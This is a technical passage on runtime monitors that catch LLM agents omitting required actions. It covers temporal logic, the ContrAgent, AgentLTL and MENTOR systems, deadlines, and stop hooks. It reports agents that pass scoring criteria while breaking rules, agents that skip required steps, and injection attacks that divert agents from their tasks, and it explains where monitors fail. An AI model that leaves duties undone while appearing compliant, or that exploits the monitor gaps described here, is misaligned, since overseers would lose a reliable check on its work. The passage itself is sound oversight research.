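However someone makes the list, checks built on it will miss any obligation it leaves out, so an agent can appear fully compliant when it isn't. In one of Hao and colleagues' payroll tasks, an agent passed all 29 criteria, yet an independent audit of its files found that it had withheld tax at 19.5% instead of the required 22%. Either no criterion covered the rate or the judge misapplied one that did, and the score would be the same either way. Bouchekir and colleagues similarly report that their checks flag nothing when no compiled rule covers a task.

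One remedy is to check the list against its source. Hao and colleagues start with the original set of obligations and trace each one through the files, the request and the scoring criteria. Comparing only the request with the criteria would miss an obligation that both omit. Tracing from the original set can catch it, unless that set omits it too.

Li and colleagues divide the agent's instructions and other visible material into units and label each one as enforceable, advisory, abstained or leftover context. A reviewer can then read the units that produced no enforceable obligation, instead of trying to think of what might be missing.

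Comparing a list of duties with a second, independent list gives a rough measure of what the first one lacks. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to extract 509 directions from the visible material of 87 tasks. The benchmark's hidden tests, which the model never saw, contained 585 test functions. The researchers matched 573 of these to an extracted direction, but only 406 of the matches were fine-grained. In a coarse match, the list might require a report while the test also checks what the report contains. The comparison can also reveal only those missing duties that the benchmark's designers thought to test, and few companies have comparable tests for their own policies. If nobody anticipated a duty, a company may learn that its list lacks it only after the agent fails to perform it.

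## Checking a trace with temporal logic

A program can check a trace against an obligation once someone has written it down. A list of required calls is not enough, because order also matters. For example, an approval must come before the refund, and a safety report must come after the customer remark that prompted it.

Linear temporal logic is a notation for rules about order. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". Its classic form describes systems that never stop, but an agent's session ends, so monitors for agents often use a version for finite traces.

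| Symbol | In words | Meaning at a given event in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| G p | Always | p holds at this event and at every later one |
| F p | Eventually | p holds at this event or at some later one |
| X p | Next | There is a next event, and p holds there |
| O p | Once in the past | p holds at this event or held at some earlier one |

X p is false at the last event of a trace, whatever p is, because no event follows. The formula p → q means "if p, then q", and it is true whenever p is false.

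### Rules about the past and rules about the future

A precondition rule has the form "B may happen only if A happened earlier". For example, G(refund → O approval) means that no refund happens without an earlier approval. A response rule has the form "whenever A happens, B must follow". Without its 24-hour limit, the laptop policy is the response rule G(battery → F report), which means that whenever the customer mentions a swollen battery, the agent files a safety report then or later.

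Both rules concern a required action, but the precondition rule detects a missing approval only if the refund occurs. In a trace with no refund, the left side of the arrow is false at every event, so the rule holds. The response rule has the trigger on the left of the arrow and the required action on the right, so it can fail in a trace where the agent did nothing after the customer's message.

Much of the work on temporal rules for agents concerns preconditions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system that checks each proposed call against the trace so far and makes the model generate another if the call would break a rule. In their main example, a shop's agent must identify the customer before it opens an order. On simulated retail and airline tasks, the system raised compliance with such rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude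 Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. However, the agents completed only 75.2% and 70.6% of the tasks, respectively, while complying. An agent that never opens the order complies with the identification rule, so full compliance is little evidence that the agent did its job.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a rule catches an omission. A natural way to write the refund rule is "no refund until approval". In temporal logic, "p until q" also requires q to happen at some point, so an agent that neither seeks approval nor issues a refund breaks the rule. Adding "or the agent never issues a refund" makes approval only a precondition for refunds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses this longer form for a rule that allows refunds only after a policy check. In another of the paper's examples, the rule requires an approval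 to occur.

The word "before" is also ambiguous. In Kamath and colleagues' language, a "before" rule restricts a call only if the agent makes that call. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, define a "before" test that is false if either call never happens. Someone who inherits a set of rules can find out which meaning each rule uses by running it on a trace that contains only the trigger. A rule that passes will not detect that the required action is missing.

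### Why no prefix settles a response rule

A monitor that runs during the session has only a prefix of the trace, the events so far. In *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, Bauer (2010) calls a prefix bad if every possible continuation breaks the rule, and good if every possible continuation satisfies it. Either kind of prefix determines the verdict, so the monitor can stop.

In a safety rule, every violation has a bad prefix, so a monitor can always detect the violation after finitely many events. The precondition rule G(refund → O approval) is a safety rule, because a refund with no earlier approval breaks it for good. In a co-safety rule, every run that satisfies the rule has a good prefix. An example is F report, which a monitor can confirm as soon as the agent files a report. A liveness rule is one that has no bad prefixes, because every prefix has some continuation that satisfies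 it. F report is also a liveness rule, since a report could always still come. (In this literature, "safety" describes the logical form of a rule. The duty to file a safety report is not a safety rule.)

G(battery → F report) is a liveness rule, so it has no bad prefixes, and it has no good prefixes either.

1. Continue it with a report and then with events that mention no battery. Every battery remark now has a report after it, so the rule holds. The prefix was therefore not bad.
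2. Continue it instead with a new battery remark and no further reports. The rule now fails, so the prefix was not good.

No prefix, however long, settles whether the rule holds. Bauer reaches the same result for "every request eventually gets an answer" and concludes that this rule is not monitorable. A rule is monitorable if every prefix has some finite continuation that leads to a definite verdict. A prefix with no such continuation is usually called "ugly" (Bollig, 2026, in *Runtime Verification*). For the laptop rule, even the empty trace is ugly.

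The refund rule, by contrast, can be conclusively satisfied or violated. O approval stays true after the first approval, so the monitor can then report that the rule holds permanently. This is also a weakness, because one approval at the start of a session would allow every refund after it. To prevent that, the rule has to match each refund to its own approval.

These results assume that more events may follow. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) distinguishes a complete finite trace from a finite observation of a run that is still going. On a complete trace, every rule is either true or false, so a program that reads the laptop's trace after the session can report that G(battery → F report) is false. During the session, the program can't conclude this from the same events, because a report may still follow. A program can therefore detect that a response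 rule has been violated only if the trace has a known end point or the rule has a time limit, which gives the rule bad prefixes.

### The four verdicts on the laptop trace

Amjad and colleagues study a logic in which a rule checked against a running system can be true, false or not yet known. For the laptop rule, the answer would be "not yet known" before the customer mentions the battery, after she mentions it, and after the agent files the report. That answer is correct, but it doesn't tell the shop whether a report is outstanding.

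Xiao and colleagues use four verdicts, splitting the unknown cases by whether the rule would hold if the trace stopped now.

- Permanently true: the rule holds now and under every continuation.
- Currently true: the rule would hold if the trace stopped now, but some continuation would break it.
- Currently false: the rule would fail if the trace stopped now, but some continuation would satisfy it.
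- Permanently false: the rule fails now and under every continuation.

A small automaton can compute these verdicts. An automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads events. The laptop rule needs two states, "nothing owed" and "report owed". The automaton starts in "nothing owed". A battery remark moves it to "report owed", a report moves it back, and every other event leaves it where it is. The rule is currently true in "nothing owed" and currently false in "report owed". Neither verdict is permanent, because the automaton can always move from one state to the other.

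The table follows the laptop trace through this automaton. For comparison, the last column shows a precondition rule, G(refund → O lookup), which requires the agent to look up the order before issuing a refund.

| Event | State of the automaton | Report after a battery remark | Lookup before a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session starts | Nothing owed | Currently true | Currently true |
| The customer mentions the swollen battery | Report owed | Currently false | Currently true |
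| The agent looks up the order | Report owed | Currently false | Permanently true |
| The agent issues the refund | Report owed | Currently false | Permanently true |
| The session ends | Report owed | False | True |

The precondition monitor's verdict is final after the lookup, so no later omission by the agent can change it. The response monitor shows that a required action is outstanding from the customer's message onwards, but it cannot detect a violation until the session ends. If the agent had filed the report after the refund, the response monitor's verdict would have returned to "currently true", but it would not have become permanent because the customer could still mention another battery.

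The automaton's two states are too few if the customer returns more than one laptop. Suppose she returns two, both with swollen batteries, and the agent files one report. That report moves the automaton to "nothing owed", although the shop still needs a second report. The rule has to specify which laptop each report covers: for every laptop x, G(battery(x) → F report(x)). A monitor then has to track each laptop separately.

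### Enforcing a response rule during the run

Xiao and colleagues' monitor, ContrAgent, applies the four verdicts to live agents. The operator writes each rule as a contract with two parts. The assumption is what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorisation data from a policy service. The guarantee is what the agent must do as long as the assumption holds. The battery rule belongs in the guarantee because it requires the agent to act when a trigger arises during the run.

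At each event, ContrAgent gives the contract the value IDLE if the assumption has permanently failed, FAIL if the guarantee has permanently failed but the assumption has not, and ACTIVE otherwise. ACTIVE therefore covers both a session in which no required action is pending and one in which the safety report is still pending. To tell them apart, the operator needs the underlying verdict on the guarantee, which is currently true in the first case and currently false in the second.

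ContrAgent stores the formula that the rest of the run still has to satisfy and rewrites it after each event, instead of building the whole automaton in advance. In the laptop example, the formula starts as G(battery → F report). After the customer's remark, it becomes F report ∧ G(battery → F report), and after a report it returns to its original form. The work per event depends on the rule rather than the length of the trace, so long sessions do not slow the monitor down.

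During the run, ContrAgent blocks a call only if it would make a guarantee permanently false. No call can do that to a response rule, so ContrAgent adds a check at the end of the session. For each guarantee still pending, it sends the agent a message asking it to perform the missing action. If the agent still doesn't, the contract's value becomes FAIL. In the laptop case, the customer would get her refund without waiting, and the agent would then get a reminder about the safety report.

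Xiao and colleagues also describe enforcing a duty immediately by replacing "eventually" with "next". Under G(battery → X report), ContrAgent instructs the agent to file the report as its next action and rejects any other action it proposes. A violation shows up one action after the trigger. But this rule is far stricter than the shop's policy. It would block the lookup that gives the agent the order number for the report and stop the agent from asking the customer which laptop she means.

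Two such rules can also leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose another policy requires an identity check as the next action whenever a customer gives a new address. If the customer mentions her battery and her new address in the same message, no single action satisfies both rules, and the monitor would reject every call. ContrAgent looks for conflicts by testing whether some trace satisfies every contract. These two would pass, because a trace in which neither trigger occurs satisfies both.

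A less strict rule allows a few actions in between. AgentLTL, the rule language by Elkoussy and Perez, can require one call within a given number of steps of another. This leaves room for the lookup and still gives the rule bad prefixes. But the limit is measured in the agent's calls, so an agent that stops making calls never reaches it. "Next" has the same problem, because the monitor can reject every other action but cannot make the agent act.

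### What the tests of ContrAgent measured

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven areas of customer service, such as banking and healthcare. The procedure permits what the user wants in some tasks and forbids it in others. They tested an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, on 40 tasks in each area.

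| Condition | Success on permitted tasks | Correct blocking on forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent blocked about as many forbidden tasks as the second model did, but with hardly any loss of permitted work. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the blocking rate fell from 94% to 45% when the procedure was only in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

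These results mainly test blocking forbidden calls, not detecting missing ones. An agent that did nothing would have behaved correctly on a forbidden task and failed on a permitted one. That failure would have lowered the success rate, but the rate does not show which step was missing or whether the monitor detected the omission, so the experiment does not measure recall for omissions.

The healthcare tasks show how blocking a call can lead to an omission. Success on these tasks fell from 90% to 83% with ContrAgent. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the agent, which was told that its call was blocked and was free to try again, but did not. Even when the monitor prevents a wrong call, the user still has a problem if the agent never makes the right one.

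Missing rules limited detection too. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had done something forbidden, the contracts caught 75.1%. Correcting the most important test, which checks whether the goal action succeeded, raised this to only 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the contracts rather than errors in reading the traces.

Another of their experiments comes closer to omissions. They wrote 37 rules from the policies of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and checked 4,464 recorded runs against them. In the telecom tasks, 46% of the successful runs by o4-mini took an action without first looking up the customer's data usage. This did not affect the score because τ²-bench scores only the final state of the database. But the rule is again a precondition, which the monitor could check because the later action took place.

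ContrAgent also replayed attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in emails and other material the agent reads. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only diverted the agent from its work, which can deliberately cause an omission. The contracts in this test blocked calls to suspicious recipients, so they had nothing to block when the agent left the user's task undone.

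### Scoring "eventually" rules after the run

Elkoussy and Perez divide rules by whether they have bad prefixes, which are partial traces that break the rule no matter what happens next. If a rule has them, AgentLTL can check it before each call and block the call. If it has none, AgentLTL checks it after the run ends. Their example G(search → F cite) requires a citation after every search. A citation could still come at any point during the run, so only the finished trace can show that one is missing.

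The same division can apply within a single rule. Suppose a procedure requires exactly three calls to a tool. A fourth call breaks the rule permanently, so an online monitor can block it. After a prefix with only two calls, the third could still come, so a missing call shows up only in the final score.

AgentLTL can also apply a rule to each of several objects, as in "the agent eventually wrote back every file it read". It collects the objects from the finished trace and checks the rule for each. This would handle the two swollen batteries if both laptops appeared in the trace. But AgentLTL does not check objects that never entered the trace, and if there are no objects to check, the rule counts as satisfied. An agent that was supposed to read five files and read none would pass the rule about writing them back. To catch such omissions, the list of objects has to come from outside the trace,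 such as from the customer's order.

The final score is the total weight of the rules that the run satisfied divided by the total weight of all rules, so a high score can hide a serious omission. In one task, the weights add up to 46.5 and a rule about the number of calls weighs 3, so a run that broke only that rule would score 0.94. An operator who cares about one duty has to look at the result for that rule, which AgentLTL also provides.

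Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. With no enforcement, AgentLTL only scored the finished run. In the "block and warn" setting, it blocked a call that violated a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it. In the "soft block" setting, it ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. The table gives the average compliance scores.

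| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. They also made traces longer, because models continued past points where they had previously stopped early. Ending the run after a violation did worse than no enforcement for three models. When the monitor ends a run, the agent can't perform the remaining steps, so stopping it over one violation can cause several omissions.

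Most failures were on the checks of call order. Without enforcement, the models passed between 11% and 69% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls, but between 86% and 98% of the checks on how often they called each tool. These figures are hard to compare with those from the *MANTRA* benchmark, where missing calls were far more common than calls in the wrong order. AgentLTL's sequence check also fails if a single call is missing, so a long run with one missing call would fail that check while passing most of the checks on individual tools.

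The benchmark's tools were also artificial. They had names such as "tool_b" and performed fixed arithmetic, so the researchers could compute the correct sequence of calls for every task and derive the rules from it. A shop has no such sequence for a conversation with a customer. Elkoussy and Perez leave open whether the results carry over to noisier settings, and note that in practice experts would have to write the rules.

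A rule that AgentLTL cannot enforce during a run can still influence later runs through training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward based on several measures. Half of the reward depended on the compliance score, and the other half depended on the answer and the similarity to the correct trace. On two kinds of procedure absent from training, compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and the share of correct answers from 7.7% to 46.2%. Because the reward combined these measures, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the rules.

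### When the trace lacks the events in the rule

A temporal rule can check only what the trace records. Kekatos and colleagues examined this limit by replaying recorded runs from existing benchmarks, without running any agent. They used a logic that can also express time windows and refer to particular objects. Their five "obligations" are precondition rules that require approval before a risky action.

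On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, at least one of the five rules fired in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and in 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). On STAC, a benchmark of attacks that chain harmless-looking calls, the rules fired in 347 of 483 cases (71.8%). Three other monitoring programs flagged the same 347 cases, so a bug in the main program probably did not cause the errors.

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval. Each run has a single user message, which states the task at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve what the agent proposes. O approval is therefore false at every event, and G(risky → O approval) reduces to G(not risky), which fires on every risky action, including the ones the user asked for. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work often involves moving money, the rules fired in 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs. Kekatos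 and colleagues point out that a simple list of keywords would have given the same results.

Other benchmarks do contain approvals. The policy in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, requires the agent to get confirmation before changing data, and the user gave explicit permission first in 1,039 of 1,980 runs. Kekatos and colleagues could not measure attack detection there because τ-bench contains no attacks. But the comparison suggests that the problem is how attack benchmarks are set up, not the logic.

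The rules worked somewhat better when they relied on information in the traces. For bank transfers, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the approval, which the traces did not record, with a check that the recipient had appeared earlier in the account data. False alarms on benign banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. They could not test rules with time limits on the benchmarks, none of which recorded when events happened. They tested these rules on logs they had written themselves, so the results show that the monitor can apply a time limit but not how often agents break one.

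None of these figures measures how well a monitor finds omissions, because all five rules are preconditions. Incomplete traces would also cause errors with a response rule, but the type of error would depend on which side of the arrow is missing events. If the trace lacks the customer's messages, "battery" is false at every event, so G(battery → F report) always holds and the monitor misses every omission. If the trace lacks reports that the agent filed by another route, F report is false in those sessions and the monitor raises false alarms.

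AgentLTL's traces contain only tool calls and their results, so they would include the customer's remark only if a tool had returned it. ContrAgent can read messages, but it recognises a trigger by matching text patterns, so detection depends on how the customer describes the battery. It also counts only the agent's own actions as events, so a remark in the customer's last message would not trigger the rule unless the agent acted or replied afterwards. Before relying on the monitor, a shop could look for such gaps by taking a return that staff handled correctly and checking that its trace contains both the battery remark and the safety report.

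## Deadlines, clocks and the end of a session

The laptop policy allows 24 hours for the safety report. The rule G(battery → F report) leaves that limit out, so a monitor can't report a violation while more events may follow. Adding the limit produces a bounded response rule:

G(battery → F≤24h report)

Whenever the customer mentions a swollen battery, the agent must file a safety report within 24 hours. To check this, the monitor needs a timestamp on every event. If the remark has timestamp t, the trace must contain a report at that event or a later one, with a timestamp no later than t + 24 hours. If events arrive in order and one arrives with a timestamp after t + 24 hours while the report is still missing, no continuation can satisfy the rule. The trace so far is therefore a bad prefix, and the monitor can give a final verdict.

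Some deadlines depend on the case. A shop might allow 24 hours for a swollen battery but only two for a smoking one. Metric first-order temporal logic, a common notation for timed rules, accepts only constant limits. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a driving-simulator study, avoids this restriction by computing the deadline when a request arrives and storing it with the request, so the monitor only has to compare two times.

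A deadline can also be an event. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes logics in which a duty must hold before, or at the same time as, a condition that marks the deadline. The shop could require the report before the warehouse sends the laptop to a refurbisher. That rule needs no clock, but if the warehouse never sends the laptop, the report never becomes overdue.

A limit counted in events never runs out once the agent stops making calls, and it depends on which events reach the monitor. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), an agent that responds to computer incidents may apply a fix only if an approval occurred within the last six monitor steps. Each attempted or completed tool call that reaches the monitor counts as a step. If the operator filters out diagnostic calls to reduce the load, an old approval appears more recent than it is, and the monitor may accept it. Ferrando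 notes that a limit in real time requires timestamps.

### When the log goes quiet

Timestamps alone do not solve the problem, because many monitors run only when an event arrives. Suppose the customer mentions the battery on Monday at 09:00 and the refund follows at 09:07. The report is due by 09:00 on Tuesday. Nothing else happens until Thursday at 09:07, when the customer writes to ask about her receipt. The table compares a monitor that runs only on events with one that also receives a clock tick every hour.

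| Time | Monitor that runs only on events | Monitor with an hourly tick |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00, battery remark | Pending | Pending |
| Monday 09:07, refund | Pending | Pending |
| Monday 10:00 to Tuesday 09:00, no events | Does not run | Runs 24 times, pending each time |
| Tuesday 10:00, no events | Does not run | Reports a violation |
| Thursday 09:07, customer's message | Reports a violation | Reported it 47 hours and 7 minutes ago |

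Both monitors apply the same rule to the same events. The monitor with ticks detects no violation at 09:00 on Tuesday, because a report filed at that moment would still be on time, so it raises the alarm an hour later. In general, the alarm is late by at most the interval between ticks, so with a tick every five minutes it would have been raised by 09:05. The monitor without ticks raises the alarm only when the customer next writes, which is more than 48 hours late in this case and might never happen.

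A regular check is less precise than a timer for each deadline, but it needs only one scheduled job for all open obligations and can resume after a restart if the deadlines are in a database. Someone still has to schedule that job. Wu's daily analysis never ran because of a forgotten line in the scheduler, and a missing deadline check would be just as hard to notice.

### Timers and heartbeats in RTLola

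RTLola is a monitoring language that engineers have used on drones and other aircraft. It treats incoming data as streams and computes new streams from them. An event-based stream gets a new value when data arrives, while a periodic stream gets one at a fixed frequency. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) explains that a monitor without periodic streams could not detect a frozen system, because the monitor would freeze too.

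The tutorial includes a "deadline watchdog" for rules of the form "t seconds after event e, condition c must hold". Event e creates a timer and a check, both set to run t seconds later. If c is false at that moment, RTLola reports a missed deadline, and it then removes both. The shop would have to define c as "a report on this laptop exists", because "a report is arriving now" would be false at the deadline even if the agent had filed the report 19 hours earlier.

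RTLola can also create a separate watchdog for each value of a parameter, such as a laptop's serial number, so two laptops with swollen batteries get two watchdogs. If the customer mentions the same battery again at 11:00, RTLola does not create a second watchdog for it, so the original deadline stands.

Periodic streams can also detect missing data. In the tutorial's drone example, the monitor checks every ten seconds whether another aircraft has sent its position, and treats the aircraft as out of range if not. *Automatic Optimizations for Stream-based Monitoring Languages* (2020) gives a rule that counts GPS readings over the last two seconds and raises an alarm if there are fewer than ten. A regular signal whose absence indicates a fault is called a heartbeat.

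An agent's software could send a heartbeat every minute. If the heartbeats stop, the agent may have crashed or the connection to its log may have failed, so the monitor should not treat the lack of a safety report in the log as evidence that nobody filed one. But heartbeats can't detect the omission itself, because an agent that has skipped the report keeps sending them while it waits for its next customer.

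Replaying an old log can again leave a missed deadline undetected. *RTLola Interpreter* (Kohn, Schledjewski and colleagues, 2020) describes an offline mode in which the program takes the time from the log and its periodic checks depend on the time that passes between events. A log that ends at 09:07 on Monday therefore never reaches Tuesday's deadline, so whoever runs the replay has to add a final entry with a later timestamp.

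### Absence patterns in Apache Flink

Companies that already process large streams of events can look for omissions in those streams. Apache Flink, an open-source stream processor, has a library that searches a stream for patterns. In the laptop case, the pattern would be a remark about a battery "not followed by" a report within 24 hours.

Apache Flink's *FlinkCEP* documentation states that a pattern cannot end with "not followed by" unless it has a time window. Without one, Flink would never reach a point at which the pattern had matched, as with the unbounded response rule. In *Support Pattern end with notFollowedBy with window*, Ma proposed the windowed form to find customers who create an order but don't pay within ten minutes. The order puts the pattern into a pending state. If the window closes without a payment, Flink outputs the order as a successful match.

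An operator can also write the positive pattern, a battery remark followed by a report within 24 hours. This is riskier because it matches the cases in which the agent filed the report. An omission is an incomplete match, which Flink discards when the window closes unless the operator has added a handler for timed-out matches. With either pattern, the operator has to group the events by laptop.

Even with a window, Flink may not register that time has passed. When it uses the timestamps in the events, it tracks time with a watermark, which marks how far time has advanced in the stream and often comes from the latest event. Apache Flink's *Event Time*, from an older version of the documentation, warns that such a watermark cannot advance during a gap in the data, so windows stay open and produce no output. The laptop pattern would then behave like the monitor without ticks and match on Thursday.

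Apache Flink's *Generating Watermarks* gives an example that avoids this by setting the watermark to the computer's own time minus five seconds. Another option, `withIdleness`, marks a quiet stream as idle so it does not hold back the others. It helps when the refund system is busy and the chat is quiet, but not when all the streams are quiet, because none supplies a later time.

Moving the watermark by the computer's clock can cause false alarms. Suppose the agent files the report at 08:59 on Tuesday, but the safety team's system takes ten minutes to deliver the record. By then the watermark has passed the deadline and Flink has flagged an omission. Flink also doesn't process events that arrive behind the watermark, although the operator can collect them separately. A lag of 15 minutes instead of five seconds would prevent this false alarm but delay every real alarm by about 15 minutes.

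### Checking when the agent tries to stop

A check that runs when the agent tries to finish can detect an omission while the agent still has the case open and could file the report in seconds, whereas a clock detects it only after the deadline.

This check can go in Claude Code's "Stop" hook, which runs when the agent finishes a response. According to Implexa's *Complete Claude Code hooks reference*, the operator's program receives the location of the session's transcript and can return "block" with a reason, which makes the agent continue. In the laptop case, the program could search the transcript for a remark about the battery with no safety report, then return the order number and an instruction to file the report.

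Such a program must eventually let the agent stop, even if the required action hasn't been performed. If the safety team's form is down, the agent will try, fail and stop again, and the hook could keep it running forever. Claude Code therefore passes a flag, `stop_hook_active`, which the program must check to avoid an endless loop. On a repeated attempt, the program could alert a person and let the agent stop. Errors in the program itself are harder to notice. Crosley warns in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that exit code 2 blocks the agent but exit code 1, the usual sign of a failed program, does not. A check that crashes with exit code 1 would therefore let the agent stop as if the check had passed.

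Anthropic also lists the hook among those that run once per turn, so it can run many times before a task is finished. The Stop hook in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has the same scope. An agent that asks "Which of the two laptops do you mean?" has finished its turn but not its task. If the hook blocks every stop until the report exists, the agent cannot wait for the customer's answer and may guess. The program has to distinguish a pause from an attempt to close the case, which is easier if closing the case requires a separate call.

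In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the *MANTRA* benchmark, the agent ends its run by calling `done`. Software translates a manual into temporal rules, then turns the rules into a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and its environment, which determines their results. At each point, the software works out which calls would make compliance impossible and which would bring an unfulfilled duty closer to completion. Calling `done` while a duty is open would make compliance impossible, so MENTOR blocks the call and suggests one that would help fulfil the duty.

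One test shows why this matters for actions like the safety report. A user asks for some software, and the manual requires the agent to check its tier, scan it for vulnerabilities and install it only if the results allow. The agent must also archive the scan report before finishing. A gateway could hold the installation until the scan is complete, but the only call after the archiving step is `done`. MENTOR treats `done` as a call with preconditions, so a gateway can block it if the report hasn't been archived. A failed archiving attempt doesn't satisfy the precondition, and the rule must explicitly include any waiver the manual allows.

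In the *MANTRA* tests, agents could make up to 40 calls, and MENTOR stopped blocking `done` after 25, whether or not duties were still open. This limit keeps a mistaken rule from blocking the agent indefinitely, but it also means an agent that makes enough calls can finish without filing the report. In the same software task, a competing system that uses a language model as judge mistakenly kept blocking the agent from finishing because it did not detect that the agent had archived the report.

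Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded on all five attempts at a task. With MENTOR's written feedback, GPT-5.4 mini improved in all four *MANTRA* domains they tested, for example from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, and its increase from 23% to 26% on retail tasks was smaller than the standard error. These scores combine call order, input values and missing actions, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from refusing `done`.

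MENTOR also does not fit the laptop case as it stands. A language model extracts the facts of the task from the opening request, and after that, MENTOR tracks only tool calls and their results. If the customer mentions the battery in a later message, MENTOR opens no duty and the agent can call `done` immediately. The researchers say the method is not suited to settings that require interaction with people.

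### Duties that outlast the session

When the laptop session ends, the safety report is not yet overdue, but the hook can reasonably prompt the agent to file it because the agent has everything it needs.

Other duties can't be completed before the session ends. If the policy also required the agent to confirm within five days that the laptop had reached a recycling centre, blocking the end of the session wouldn't help, because the laptop would still be at the customer's home. The end check should let the agent stop and pass the duty, with its deadline, to a program that will still be running when the deadline arrives. A rule that treats the end of the session as the end of the trace, as ContrAgent's final check does, would report a violation five days before the deadline.

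Some sessions never end properly. Claude Code runs a separate hook, "StopFailure", when a model service error ends a turn, but that hook cannot make the agent continue, according to The Prompt Shelf. Codex had no hook for user interruptions until August 2026, and Vaughan (2026), in *Interrupt Hooks in Codex CLI v0.150.0*, reports that the new hook does not cover interruptions of sub-agents. If the computer loses power, no hook runs at all. A customer who closes her browser halfway through a return may leave the session open indefinitely, with the agent waiting for a reply.

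The shop could treat a session as abandoned after, say, 30 minutes without an event, and then run the same check as at a normal end. The program that measures those 30 minutes has to run outside the agent's process, or a crash would stop both. The 24-hour deadline also needs a timer outside the process, because a timer in the agent's memory is lost in a crash, and sessions that crash are the most likely to contain unfinished work.

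### What a monitor can force

So far, the monitor has only raised alarms, refused calls and sent reminders. Whether it can guarantee that a required action happens depends on what it can do. Fred Schneider's security automata, an early formal model of enforcement, can only halt a program when its next action would break a rule. Halting an agent can prevent a wrong refund but can't produce a safety report, and an agent halted after missing the deadline can't file the report late.

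Edit automata, which Jay Ligatti and colleagues introduced, can also suppress an action or insert one on the system's behalf (Cassar, 2018, *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*). A monitor of this kind with access to the safety team's form could therefore file the missing report itself.

Cassar requires such a monitor to be sound, meaning that it always enforces the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves correct behaviour alone. For a response rule, it is hard to meet both requirements. A monitor that files the report at 09:00 on Monday, as soon as the customer mentions the battery, is sound but not transparent, because an agent that would have filed the report at 09:05 now creates a duplicate. Waiting until Tuesday gives the agent time to file the report itself, but a monitor that runs only when an event occurs would then miss the deadline.

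Later work on proactive enforcement addresses this by giving the monitor a clock, so that it can cause an action shortly before the deadline even if no event arrives. How early it must start depends on how long the action takes. If the safety form can take ten minutes with retries, the monitor has to start by 08:50 on Tuesday. The guarantee also depends on the form working, which the monitor doesn't control.

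MENTOR can apply a weaker kind of force to models whose word-by-word probabilities are accessible. It sets the probability of text that would complete a forbidden call to zero and raises the probability of text that leads to a useful one, by more with each step that the agent puts off the useful call. This raised the success rates of Llama 3.1, a small model that often failed to follow written feedback, from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. The monitor still relies on the agent to generate a call, so it can't help after a crash.

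A monitor that acts for the agent can also do harm. It usually has less information about the case than the agent does. If the swollen battery turned out to be in a device from another shop, the monitor might file a false report because it matched only the words "swollen battery". It could also repeat a completed action whose confirmation was lost. The monitor needs permission to use the tool, so an attacker who can fake a trigger could cause real actions. Unless the log records that the monitor filed the report, the shop will count the case as a success for the agent and won't learn that the agent keeps failing to file reports.

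For most duties, it is therefore safer for the monitor to create a task for a person that includes the order number and the deadline. Automatic action makes more sense when the action uses few resources, is easy to reverse and is harmless if repeated, and when the trigger comes from structured data rather than from a sentence in a chat.

### Choosing the deadline

The policy sets the report's deadline, but the shop can raise an alarm earlier. An earlier alarm leaves more time to act but also flags more reports that would have arrived anyway.

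In an invented example, an agent has to report 1,000 swollen batteries, each in a separate report. It files 800 reports within an hour, another 100 within four hours, 30 more within 12 hours and 20 more within 24 hours. It never files the remaining 50.

| Alarm if no report after | Alarms | Real omissions | False alarms | Time left before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 200 | 50 | 150 | 23 hours |
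| 4 hours | 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 hours |
| 12 hours | 70 | 50 | 20 | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | 50 | 50 | 0 | None |

Every setting finds all 50 omissions, so recall is the same. With the one-hour alarm, three out of four alarms are false. If a person spends five minutes checking each alarm, the checks take almost 17 hours, compared with less than six hours for the 12-hour alarm. The 24-hour setting produces no false alarms, but every alarm comes too late to meet the deadline.

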